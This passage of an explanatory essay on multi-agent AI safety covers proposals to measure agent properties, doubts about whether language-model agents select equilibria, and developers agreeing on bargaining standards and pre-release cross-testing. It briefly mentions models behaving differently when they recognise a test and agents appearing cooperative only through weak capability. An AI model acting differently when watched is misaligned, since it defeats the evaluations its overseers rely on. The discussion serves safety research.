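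In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli proposes organising the work around properties of agents instead, such as trustworthiness, spite and how easily others can exploit them. Researchers would measure each property and study how it affects what happens between agents. Tilli argues that another round of prisoner's dilemmas is unlikely to help because the games are too simple, models have probably seen them in training, and small changes in wording can change the results. A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a 2026 conference version of the proposal, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

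But the effect of a property depends on the situation. The Foundation itself notes that a tendency to punish can promote cooperation or conflict. It can deter cheating in a repeated social dilemma, but it can also start a feud between two agents with different ideas of what each owes the other, as it did in Stastny and colleagues' Coin Game. Someone who measures punitiveness therefore still needs to know which kind of problem the agents face. Tilli would still use simulated scenarios to check whether an agent's properties predict its behaviour, and the three kinds of problem could provide such checks.

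### Do agents really select equilibria?

The threefold division assumes that agents face a set of equilibria and end up at one of them. Hammond and colleagues call it contentious to describe agents as "selecting" equilibria, or to assume that there is always a right one to find. Tewolde similarly argues that even if a cooperative equilibrium exists, a language model may not recognise it, choose it or carry it out correctly.

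Current models give good reason for doubt. Cobben and colleagues found that a model can stop cooperating when the story around a game is removed. Tilli warns that an agent may appear cooperative merely because it isn't good at pursuing its own goals. Its behaviour could then change as it becomes more capable, even in the same game.

However, bargaining can fail even if neither agent thinks about equilibria. If one agent has learned never to offer more than 40% of a gain and another has learned to refuse anything below half, they will fail to agree. Torges likewise treats the game-theoretic terms as idealisations of a broader worry that AI systems may differ in how they decide which deals are acceptable and which threats to believe.

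The doubt about equilibria is more serious for predictions. The payoffs show which agreements agents could keep if they responded to incentives, but not what a particular model will do. A developer can use the three categories to decide what to test, but still has to test the model.

### Agreeing on standards before deployment

Separately built agents may have incompatible standards, and one solution is for their developers to agree on standards in advance. Torges thinks this may be easier for present-day developers than for their future AI systems, because the developers don't yet know which standard would favour them but do know that a catastrophic conflict would be bad for everyone. The choice therefore looks to them more like a pure coordination problem, which they can solve by talking.

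This is plausible for a company whose agents serve both buyers and sellers, since a rule favouring sellers would help some of its customers and hurt others. It is less plausible for rival governments that already know who has the stronger military or larger economy.

Developers can't simply write a principle of fairness into a trained model and expect it to follow it exactly. Torges suggests several things they could agree on instead:

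- a welfare function to use in training, with rules for identifying and punishing violations;
- shared instructions for the people who rate agents' behaviour in negotiations;
- written guidelines for what agents should do when the stakes are high;
- a procedure for resolving disputes.

One such procedure is collaborative game specification, in which agents combine their views of a situation into a shared model and then apply an agreed solution to it. This could also reduce the danger from conflicting beliefs about threats. But two agents that both value equality can still clash if they measure gains from different disagreement points.

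Developers could also avoid the problem by building one system together. Their agents would then have nothing to negotiate, but the developers would have to agree on whose goals the system serves and who controls it. Torges thinks this might be better for the world but is unsure whether developers would choose it over building compatible systems. The cost of running a joint organisation is a weak reason to choose compatible systems, but a small number of private developers who understood the stakes would have strong reasons to build a joint system.

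According to Torges, an agreement on compatible standards would be largely self-enforcing, since a developer that abandoned it alone would risk failed negotiations. Reaching such an agreement is harder than keeping it. If one developer is clearly ahead, the others can adapt to its standard. But in a close race, each may fix its own standard before seeing what the others have done. If developers release new versions repeatedly, they may hold out in the hope that their rivals will adapt.

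Torges suggests that developers test their agents against each other before release, in shared training environments or tournaments. This could reveal incompatibilities even if nobody had thought about bargaining theory. A rule that every new system must work with existing ones would have a similar effect. But it would also reward whoever released a system first, so it might speed up the race between developers.

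Existing standards such as A2A show that competitors can agree on how their agents exchange messages. Agreeing on how those agents divide gains is legally riskier, because antitrust law restricts what competitors may agree on. Torges leaves open how much the law would allow. The antitrust concern is real, because a shared standard that helps agents reach deals could also help sellers' agents keep prices high.
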